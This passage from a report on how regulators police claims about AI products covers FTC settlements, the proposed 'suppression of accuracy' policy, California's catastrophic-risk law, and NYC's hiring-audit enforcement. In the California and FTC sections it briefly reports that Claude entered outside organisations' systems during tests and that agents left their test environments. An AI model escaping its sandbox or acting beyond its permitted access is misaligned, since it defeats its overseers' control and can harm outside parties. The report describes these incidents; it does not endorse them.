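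| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops using AI-powered software | Customers lost more than $15 million | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; ban on selling business opportunities | Part of the 2024 sweep |
| Growth Cave | Significant income from its business opportunities | Customers lost nearly $50 million | $48.6 million judgments, partly suspended; asset sales; similar ban | Settlement, January 2026 |
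| Air AI | Substantial earnings, with a refund or buy-back guarantee | False earnings claims, refunds refused | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; similar ban | Settlement, March 2026 |

The largest judgments are in this group, and the smallest of the three is about 17 times the combined payment from Cox and its partners. PPC Land describes another case, against Click Profit, in which the sellers used purported AI technology and false celebrity endorsements to seem legitimate.

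But the judgments mostly measure what customers lost, and the sellers often can't pay. The FTC required Air AI's operators to hand over only $50,000 of their $18 million judgment. Cox is paying more than 17 times that amount in cash, although the judgment against Air AI was about 20 times as large as Cox's payment. In the Growth Cave case, the FTC settled with the operations manager for $35,000, but the two co-chief executives must sell millions of dollars' worth of assets, including a house, a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari.

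The FTC often names owners personally in these cases. It sued Air AI's three owners along with the companies in August 2025, by a 3-0 vote (FTC, 2025). Banning the owners matters because they could otherwise close the company and sell the same scheme under another name.

AI is often a minor part of cases about earnings claims. The orders against Growth Cave's chief executives bar misleading statements about AI, but they also cover testimonials, earnings claims and credit repair. Customers would have lost just as much if the same people had promised the same income from ordinary software. The total sums in "AI washing" cases (those about exaggerated or invented uses of AI) therefore mostly measure fraud in the sale of business opportunities.

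### Why product claims cost sellers less

Part of the gap comes from the law on refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC can't use its usual route into federal court to recover customers' money when a seller has breached only Section 5. The FTC can still recover money in court from sellers who break certain rules. Air AI allegedly broke two of these, on telemarketing and business opportunities. The FTC also charged Growth Cave under the business opportunity rule and a credit repair law.

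No comparable federal rule covers a false accuracy rate. If the seller refuses to settle, the FTC generally has to win an administrative order first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC might fail at the second step if the seller sincerely overestimated its detector's accuracy.

The first step has also become less certain, because in March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's in-house order against Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, and questioned how the agency judges deceptive advertising internally. PPC Land notes that the ruling doesn't obviously threaten settlements, since the companies have agreed to them. However, the ruling may give companies in future cases a better reason not to settle.

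### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. In the 2024 sweep, the FTC alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people and acted unfairly by selling a tool that produced many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr accepted an order barring it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials.

Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that the possibility of misuse wasn't enough. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House then told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

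On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside. According to DiResta, it did so because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive material itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it had reason to know its users would break the law. The FTC concluded that, without a violation, the order burdened innovation with no benefit to offset that burden.

Krawiec, of the law firm Skadden, calls this part of a "new trajectory" in AI enforcement. It changes little for assurance claims, because nobody had accused Rytr of misdescribing its product. Ferguson voted for the DoNotPay and IntelliVision actions before he became chairman. After he became chairman, the agency finished the Workado case and brought the Air AI and Cox cases. The Cox case uses the "means and instrumentalities" theory again, but MindSift allegedly supplied Cox with false sales material, whereas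 Rytr supplied a writing tool that its customers could use honestly.

The reversal leaves people who rely on reviews less protected. The FTC can still pursue a seller who produces fake reviews, but a thousand small sellers are harder to find than the one company that makes the tool. Ferguson answers that anyone who accepts this argument would also have to condemn many useful products.

### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

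In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that an AI company may be deceiving its users if it steers a model's answers towards aims the users don't expect. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to a company that changes its answers to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act.

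The argument has four steps, which Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, sets out in more detail:

1. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate and useful answers.
2. Customers reasonably expect this.
3. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other aim defeats the expectation.
4. Complying with a state law is no excuse, and a state law that requires deception gives way to federal law.

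A company could avoid the problem by disclosing the other aim prominently enough to change what users expect. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally wouldn't count.

The proposal has some merit because users can rarely detect this kind of steering. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance. To avoid liability for discriminatory results, the vendor secretly adds five points to the scores of one group. If the original predictions were accurate, the employer now has a worse ranking than it paid for. Disclosure would let the employer decide whether it wanted the adjustment.

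The FTC also says the Colorado law "appears to coerce" companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideology. Inside Privacy more cautiously describes a possible incentive to alter outputs, because companies may face liability when their customers' use of AI leads to discriminatory outcomes.

### What the critics answer

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats any correction of bias as a loss of accuracy. The FTC's view can be wrong, as the hiring example shows. If the tool had learned from managers who rated women five points too low, adding five points to women's scores would make them less accurate as predictions of managers' ratings but more accurate as predictions of how well people do the job. The FTC would have to decide which kind of accuracy the buyer expected.

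The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF made the broadest case against the proposal in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They argue that choosing how a model answers is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. Similarly, they say, the FTC could not order a newspaper that promises the truth to change its editorial policy or print a warning about its ideology. They also object that the proposal singles out one side of a political dispute, because its examples of improper aims include "equity" and correcting "historical injustices".

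Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) cites a 2004 precedent in which the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. The article also describes Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic outlook and promises to tell the truth. Users might be unsure how to interpret the two statements together, so even a frank disclosure might not satisfy the FTC.

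The most telling criticism for assurance claims comes from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which say the proposal cites no survey, no study of what users understand and no complaints. Yet the same document reminds companies that they must substantiate their claims. The FTC has long said that it sometimes needs outside evidence to show what an implied claim means, and a claim about the aims of every AI system seems likely to need it.

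A tester can sample a language model's factual answers and count the mistakes, as the Stanford researchers did with legal research tools. The groups therefore overstate the problem when they call accuracy "incoherent" for language models, though no single number covers everything a model writes, including poems and advice.

Their own example also helps the FTC a little. They note that the proposal quotes xAI marketing Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic marketing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and argue that these are different promises that buyers can compare. But both promise something close to truth. The FTC could bring an ordinary deception case against a company that made such a promise and secretly trained its model to give false answers. The proposal is most doubtful where a company has made no such promise and the FTC infers one from the fact that the company sells AI.

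The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on 31 July. The statement was still a proposal in mid-August, when DiResta wrote about it. A final version wouldn't bind the courts, since a policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law. The FTC would have to bring a case to find out whether judges agree, and the outcome would probably depend on what the company had told its customers.

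### Chatbots, children and therapy

State attorneys general enforce their states' bans on deceptive practices, so their cases don't depend on the FTC's priorities. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies and Florida's complaint against OpenAI are both examples. Several other state actions concern chatbots that children use.

Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over its My AI chatbot, alleging among other things that the company had misled users about the chatbot's safety. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, accusing it of deceiving families and endangering children. The company had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The ban may protect children in future, but it doesn't settle whether the company's earlier statements to parents were true.

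These cases are much harder than the one against Cox because "safe for teenagers" has no agreed measure, and a state has to show what the company said, how parents understood it and how the product behaved. Internal records can help. If a company's own tests showed frequent sexual or self-harm content while the company reassured parents on its website, the state wouldn't need a precise definition of safety to show that the reassurance was misleading.

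Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation in August 2025 into Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as mental health tools. His office said some chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and invented qualifications. Both companies pointed to disclaimers telling users that the characters weren't real people.

Older advertising law rarely had to deal with a product that could make false claims of its own, as a chatbot may do during a conversation. On some services another user wrote the character, so the company may never have approved the words "I am a licensed therapist". A state can argue that the company built the system, earns money from it and could block the phrase. Disclaimers are also less effective in a chat than on a web page. A banner stating that everything is fiction may not counteract an hour of talking with a character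 that insists it is qualified, especially for a distressed teenager.

Ferguson seems to favour holding companies responsible for what their systems do. Zweifel-Keegan reports that, at an event in September 2026, Ferguson criticised people who describe AI agents as if they were persons, because this could shield companies from liability. As an example, he said that if someone tells a tool to do something, nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

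### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes beyond ordinary consumer protection by barring developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. If their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, these developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

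"Catastrophic" covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false statement about teenagers' safety would usually fall outside the rule. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a large developer faces up to $1 million for each violation.

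The rule exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but had run no relevant tests could fail the second condition. The exemption still makes the rule more forgiving than federal deception law, under which good intentions are no defence. The rule also bans false and misleading statements without expressly requiring developers to have evidence in advance. An untested claim about catastrophic risk that turned out to be true would therefore carry less legal risk in California than a similar claim about a detector's accuracy does under the FTC's rules.

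Anthropic's risk ratings show how the exception might work. The company rated catastrophic risk from several models "very low" in 2026, before it knew that Claude had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Even if a court considered that rating wrong, Anthropic could argue that it had relied on the facts it had. A critic could reply that a careful company would have searched its test records sooner. The law doesn't specify how much searching is reasonable.

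An early allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

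Under the FTC's approach, ambiguity counts against the seller. California's exception could make ambiguity help the company, because a company that honestly followed one reasonable reading of its own framework has a defence. Developers would then have less reason to write their frameworks precisely. The attorney general could limit this by treating a reading as unreasonable if the company adopted it only after someone complained.

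Federal officials have since become interested in frontier developers too. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports from late September 2026 that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The inquiry reportedly covers the control of AI agents, the handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. The investigation doesn't establish that any of them broke the law. He also expects the FTC to enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week, since a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers.

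### Claims made to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to guide investments, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

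In January 2025, the SEC issued an order against Presto Automation over false claims about its product for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances. Prosecutors made a similar but more extreme allegation against the founder of the shopping app nate.

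These cases resemble the Cox case more than the Workado one because the SEC or prosecutors could compare each claim with how the company operated, without measuring how good the AI was. A restaurant customer may not care who takes the order, but investors do, because a company that needs a person for every order has very different costs from one that doesn't.

Fleischaker notes that the SEC unit for emerging technologies now treats false AI claims as a priority, and that shareholders have filed several class actions in 2026. Shareholders can sue over a broader range of statements than regulators have time to pursue. But these suits often follow a fall in the share price, so a misleading accuracy claim that doesn't lower the price may never reach court this way.

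### The advertising industry's own reviews, and cases abroad

In the United States, an industry body called the National Advertising Division also reviews AI advertisements and recommends changes. Its decisions have no legal force, but regulators and claimants' lawyers can cite them.

In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, a US industry self-regulatory body, recommended that Apple change or drop the phrase "Available Now" for Apple Intelligence because some of the advertised features, including improvements to Siri, weren't available yet. Apple disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

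Two months later the division reviewed Microsoft's productivity claims for its Copilot assistant. Microsoft had advertised that up to 75 percent of users said they were more productive after using it for some weeks. The division found that the study measured whether people felt more productive, and recommended that Microsoft change or drop the claim. This is a problem of construct validity, which is subtler than the problems in most of the FTC's cases. People who enjoy a tool may finish no more work with it, so a fair test would compare the output of staff with and without Copilot.

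Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case around the start of 2026, without finding that the company had broken the law, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The case concerned information DeepSeek failed to give users, whereas most of the American cases concern claims that companies made. Users can learn from a clearer warning that errors happen, but not how often.

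Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it sold Copilot. It alleged that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers that they had to accept the assistant at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning that they could keep their old plan. The allegation is about prices and plan options, so the case can't show how Australian courts would treat a claim that an AI product was accurate or safe.

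Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide whether a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court. Companies therefore have more to fear when the authority uses its power to demand evidence for their factual claims.

### What the cases can show

A settlement leaves the FTC's allegations untested. Nobody cross-examines the agency's experts, and a company may settle even when the FTC's case is weak, because a trial would cost more. In the Workado case, for example, a trial would probably have exposed the agency's mistake in publicising the detector's sensitivity as its overall accuracy. The allegations still deserve some weight, because the agency had access to company records and the commissioners had to find reason to believe that the company had broken the law.

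The cases are also unrepresentative, because a regulator with few staff will prefer allegations that are easy to prove. The allegations in the five cases in the first table were unusually easy to support. Cox's service allegedly used no voice data, and DoNotPay had no test to back its claim. In the Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv cases, other people had already documented the products' failures.

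A seller that advertises 98 percent accuracy for a detector that is 90 percent accurate is much less likely to appear in such a list. To prove the exaggeration, the FTC would need a fair set of texts large enough to rule out chance, and an answer to the seller's argument that its customers submit different material. The record therefore can't show that moderate exaggeration is rare. It also can't show what share of AI claims are false, since nobody has counted the claims that regulators examined and found to be sound.

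The rise in cases is no better as a measure. More than a dozen new cases in a year could mean that sellers became less honest, that more of them began mentioning AI, or that the FTC assigned more lawyers to the subject. To tell these apart, a regulator could draw a random sample of, say, 200 AI products, ask each seller for its evidence, and publish how many had any.

### Deterrence and silence

Suppose a seller gains $1 million from a false claim, and one in 20 such sellers faces a case and has to give back the full gain. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the false claim is still profitable on average. The penalty would have to be 20 times the gain to remove the profit. These numbers are invented, and they leave out legal fees, bad publicity and industry bans, which also deter false claims. But actual penalties seem to have a similar problem, since Workado paid nothing and Air AI's operators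 paid a tiny fraction of the judgment.

The consent orders deter repetition more strongly. At the maximum penalty, a hundred later violations could cost a company more than $5 million. Other sellers can also read the orders, and a company that compiles the records required of Workado will find out whether its own claim is true. That may be the most useful effect of the cases, though it is limited to sellers who are willing to check their claims.

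However, legal risk may discourage companies from publishing test results. If a developer reports a 3 percent rate of bad behaviour, claimants can quote that number and have more evidence to use than if it had reported nothing. If lawyers advise against publishing, buyers lose imperfect but useful information.

The FTC's cases so far give careful sellers little to fear. It sued over claims of "zero bias", of over 98 percent accuracy for text the model had not been trained on, and of an AI lawyer that nobody had tested. No company in the first table was punished for reporting a limited result along with its method and limits. The reported investigation of METR could make careful reporting look riskier, because METR publishes evaluations of other companies' models. If evaluators conclude that candid reports attract subpoenas, they may publish less, even if the FTC is interested only in how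 they handle data or run their tests.

California's law deals with this problem better than a ban on false statements could by itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, so they can't stay silent, and the good-faith exception protects them if an honest, reasonable judgment turns out to be wrong. A developer can still keep its report vague or avoid looking for unfavorable evidence. The attorney general could discourage that avoidance by treating a risk rating as reasonable only if the developer had searched its own records for incidents before publishing it.

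## How overstated claims affect buyers and regulators

Regulators catch only some overstated claims, so buyers have to decide for themselves how much to believe. Buyers who believe too much overpay for bad products, but if buyers believe too little, sellers who test their products properly can't earn back what they spent on testing.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof used the used-car market to describe the danger of buyers believing too little in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). An owner knows whether a car is a bad one, or "lemon", but a buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price.

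Applied to AI products, the argument has five premises:

1. Buyers can't tell a well-tested product from an untested one before they pay.
2. Sellers know which kind they are selling.
3. The well-tested product costs more to supply.
4. Buyers know roughly what share of products are well tested, and pay accordingly.
5. Careful sellers can't prove that they are careful.

If all five are true, the price can be too low to cover a careful seller's costs.

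Suppose a hiring tool is worth $100,000 a year to an employer if it is well tested and $40,000 if it isn't. Supplying the tested tool costs $80,000 per customer, and supplying the untested one costs $30,000. Employers compete for the tools and bid the price up to what they expect a tool to be worth. If a share q of the tools is well tested, then

price = 100,000 × q + 40,000 × (1 − q) = 40,000 + 60,000 × q

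When half the tools are tested, the price is $70,000. At that price, sellers who test their tools lose $10,000 per customer, while sellers who skip testing make $40,000 per customer. The sellers who test leave the market, and the price falls to $40,000. Employers can then buy only untested tools, even though they would have paid enough for a tested one to cover the seller's costs.

Careful sellers break even only if at least two-thirds of the tools are tested. Even when three-quarters are tested, they make $5,000 per customer while careless sellers make $55,000, so careful sellers are under pressure to cut their testing.

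With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In one of Akerlof's examples, quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, owners offer only the cars they value at p or less, so the average car on offer is worth at most p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer. Since buyers would always be paying more than the average car is worth to them, no cars sell at any price.

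Akerlof's buyers aren't fooled on average, because they know what share of the cars are bad. But buyers can also simply believe overstated claims. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which employers can see the quality of each tool.

| | Employers can tell | Employers know only that half are tested | Employers believe every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a tested tool | $100,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
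| Price of an untested tool | $40,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Careful seller's profit | $20,000 | −$10,000 | $20,000 |
| Careless seller's profit | $10,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Employer's loss on an untested tool | $0 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Employers who trust sellers' claims lose the most money, but careful sellers stay in business, at least until they notice that they could earn much more without testing. Sceptical employers break even on average because they also get some tested tools cheaply, but they drive careful sellers out of business.

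### Do the premises hold for AI?

The lemons argument doesn't describe every market in which sellers know more than buyers. In *A Direct Test of the "Lemons" Model* (1982), Eric Bond compared pickup trucks that people had bought used with similar trucks that had never changed hands. The traded trucks needed no more maintenance, once he allowed for age and mileage. Buyers, sellers or both had apparently found ways around the problem. There seems to be no comparable study of AI products, so for now we can only check whether the argument's premises hold for them.

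Buyers can often tell a good product from a bad one by running a trial. Suppose a well-tested detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human essays and an untested one flags 5 percent. A school runs each on 100 old essays that it knows students wrote, and accepts a detector that flags no more than two. The good detector passes 92 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent, so this simple check is fairly reliable. But a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, because more than a third of the time a detector with the higher rate would flag none of the 100 essays. Buyers learn even less from a trial in ordinary use, where they don't know the right answers. For example, a school that tries a weapon scanner for a month can count the false alarms but doesn't find out how many knives the scanner missed.

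Sellers only partly know the quality of their products. If the FTC's allegations are right, Workado had no idea how well its detector worked on marketing copy, but it knew it hadn't tested this. A buyer would have wanted to know that too.

Much of the cost of testing is fixed. A $500,000 test adds $50,000 per customer for a seller with ten customers and $500 for a seller with a thousand. The lemons problem should therefore be worst for small sellers and specialised products.

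The fourth premise is doubtful because nobody has measured what share of AI vendors' claims are well supported. Buyers have to guess that share, and their guess may depend more on the last scandal they read about than on the products they are considering.

Warranties are the standard answer to the fifth premise, and Akerlof mentions them. A warranty is convincing if it would cost a careless seller too much to offer. Suppose the tested hiring tool rejects 10 good applicants a year and the untested one rejects 50, and the seller promises the employer a fixed sum for each such mistake. A careless seller that imitates the careful one can charge $60,000 more for its tool but has to pay for 40 more mistakes. The warranty deters imitation if it pays more than $60,000 ÷ 40 = $1,500 per mistake.

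Such a payment works only if somebody finds the mistakes. If only one wrongful rejection in five is discovered, the payment has to exceed $7,500. An employer that never sees the applicants it rejected may not discover any. Undetectable AI's refund promise is more useful to its customers because they can check in seconds whether a detector flags their text.

Reputation also depends on whether customers can see a product's failures. A transcription tool that garbles names will soon be known for it, but a hiring tool that rejects good applicants may keep excellent reviews. AI products also change quickly, so a reputation earned by last year's model may not apply to this year's.

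The lemons argument is strongest for products whose errors stay hidden, such as hiring tools, and for claims about very rare failures. It is weak when customers can see most of a product's mistakes themselves.

### What 39 fact sheets told public buyers

Many buyers try to solve the problem by asking sellers to describe their testing in writing. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the best-known form used for this in American local government.

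The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors on topics including training data and performance. Researchers read the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3 using published criteria and settled disagreements by discussion.

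The vendors explained well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this, but they were much worse at providing evidence. Twenty-one sheets reported no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. The remaining sheets gave figures like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, and none got the top score for performance. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score for training data.

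Two of the answers show how the form can put candid vendors at a disadvantage. One vendor of an office chatbot wrote that its system "demonstrates high accuracy". Another reported that 79.5 percent of its chatbot's answers were correct and to the point, against a target of 90 percent. The researchers scored the second answer higher because it contains a number, but a busy official could easily prefer the product with "high accuracy" to the one whose vendor admitted missing its target.

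Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city might care more about these results than about accuracy, but these claims need evidence too. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of an AI tool for police reports, which found that the tool didn't make officers faster. The vendor's figure may concern another product and another kind of report, so the trial doesn't refute it, but it does show why a city should ask how a vendor got such a figure before accepting it.

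### Why vendors treated the form as marketing

The coalition puts completed sheets in a public, searchable registry, so a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at one city said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

Vendors also had reasons to leave things out. Some feared that competitors would use public records requests to obtain anything they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others didn't have the information, because many of them build on a larger company's model and can't find out what it was trained on.

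A vendor that builds a permit assistant on another company's model has a good excuse for not disclosing training data, but a poor one for not reporting performance. It can still give the assistant 500 permit questions, count the mistakes, and publish the result without revealing its prompts. Fear of competitors better explains why vendors withhold their methods than why they withhold error rates, although a vendor with a mediocre error rate has an obvious reason not to publish it.

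Agencies often lacked the staff to judge technical answers, and the coalition's own review mainly checks that a sheet is complete. The agencies therefore relied on credentials they recognised, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, although these don't cover accuracy or bias. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificate existed for what the agencies wanted to know.

The sheets were still useful for starting a conversation. One vendor wrote that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process". A city can ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the software. An official at another agency said a vendor had answered imperfectly but honestly because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers recommend that agencies use the sheets to start these conversations and rely on pilots, independent audits and other governments' experience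 to judge quality. They also advise the coalition against awarding a quality badge based on the sheets alone. Such a badge would reward vendors for writing better answers, whether or not their products improved.

Kuehnert and colleagues partnered with the coalition's leaders and recruited people already active in it. Vendors who join a transparency effort are probably more open than most, so sheets from the rest of the market could well be worse. But vendors may tell a serious customer things in private that they won't put in a public registry. The study measured what vendors disclosed, not what cities bought, so it can't show that a vague sheet led to a bad purchase.

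### Do figures and labels change what people believe?

In experiments reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had people make predictions with help from a model and varied what participants were told about its accuracy. People trusted the model more, and changed their own predictions to match it more often, when its stated accuracy was higher. The performance they then saw also affected their trust and changed how much the stated accuracy mattered. This fits the lemons argument, because a claim has most influence where buyers can't observe the results.

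Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* and found that a certification label raised their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. This is encouraging if the label reflects a demanding test, but a label that doesn't will do the most damage where mistakes are most serious.

An AI product's own answers can act as a kind of accuracy claim. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a chatbot's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the wording to match the model's real confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

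The wording of a warning can matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A seller's general statement that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore not change how people use the product.

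The experiments are good evidence that claims change trust and reliance, but much weaker evidence about which product an organisation buys. None of the participants were spending an employer's money, and a procurement team with a lawyer and rival bids may behave differently.

Surveys suggest that people can rely on AI without trusting it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 percent of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Asking customers whether they trust a product is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check its output.

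### One problem or seventeen

A regulator has more power than a buyer to investigate a published claim, but it has to use that power. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The law requires bias audits of AI hiring tools.

DCWP, the department that enforces New York City's Local Law 144, had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

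The 17 problems are only potential ones, because nobody has ruled on them, and several may belong to the same company. But the two counts are far enough apart to show that the city's review was superficial. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the comptroller's explanation that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

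The comptroller's staff apparently found most of these problems by reading the published documents more carefully, so the documents were useful. A regulator that only checks whether a document exists learns much less from it. Even a careful reader can't find everything, because some problems don't appear in the documents. If an employer's data left out half of its applicants and the summary doesn't mention it, someone has to ask for the data to find out.

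A more basic limitation of the sample is that DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. Its review therefore couldn't find employers that use a hiring tool but have posted nothing. There could be many such employers. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found posted audits for only 18. Many of the others may not use a tool that the law covers, and an outsider can't tell which.

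### Why almost nobody complained

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the comptroller found only two complaints about hiring tools. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

Two complaints in two years are very weak evidence of compliance. An applicant may not know that software rejected them, and few applicants could spot a flaw in a bias audit. Filing a complaint could also be difficult. Of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached DCWP. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

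Suppose 1,000 applicants experience a violation, 2 percent of them realise it, and half of those call the hotline. If three-quarters of those ten calls don't reach DCWP, it hears from two or three people. Only the three-quarters figure comes from the audit, but the example shows how these obstacles could reduce a thousand violations to a handful of complaints.

DCWP also invites only a narrow range of complaints. Its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lets people report an employer that didn't get a bias audit, didn't post a summary or didn't give the required notices. It doesn't mention misleading or badly done audits.

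### What the city has changed

DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, and more use of the city's technical experts. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the hiring tools where appropriate, which could reveal problems that published summaries would not.

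But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all 17 potential problems. It cited limited resources. This leaves the main weakness in place, because better complaint handling can't help much if hardly anyone complains.

The department's resources have since grown. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan, became commissioner at the start of 2026. In May he reported an authorised staff of 561, the most in the department's history, though only 409 of those posts were filled (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) adds that the department has a new research and analytics division and now prioritises algorithmic decisions. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's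 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

It is unclear whether this has reached hiring tools. Levine's testimony lists cases against delivery apps, restaurants, employment agencies and a car dealer, but none about a bias audit. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP to take complaints and recommend action. The New York City Council has passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's employees but doesn't cover applicants to private companies.

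Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated hiring tools but doesn't require bias audits. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they decide discrimination claims. An employer could then offer a vendor's audit in its defence, and an overstated audit could mislead a judge as well as a customer. However, the other side in a lawsuit has a stronger reason to look for flaws in the audit than most readers of a vendor's website do.

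### Misled is not the same as harmed

An overstated claim harms a buyer only if the claim is wrong or unsupported, the buyer believes it, the belief changes what the buyer does, and the result is worse than it would have been otherwise.

The tests of detectors and legal research tools, along with the FTC's cases, provide plenty of evidence for the first of these. The experiments on accuracy figures and labels support the second and partly support the third. The evidence for the fourth is thin.

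The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed, so its investigators have less reason to measure the damage from a false accuracy claim. Much of that damage is also hard to see. A student whose work an AI detector wrongly flags, for example, may have no way to prove the error.

Losses are clearest in the cases about earnings claims, but AI was often incidental to those schemes. The amounts lost are therefore a poor measure of the harm from claims that a product is accurate or fair.

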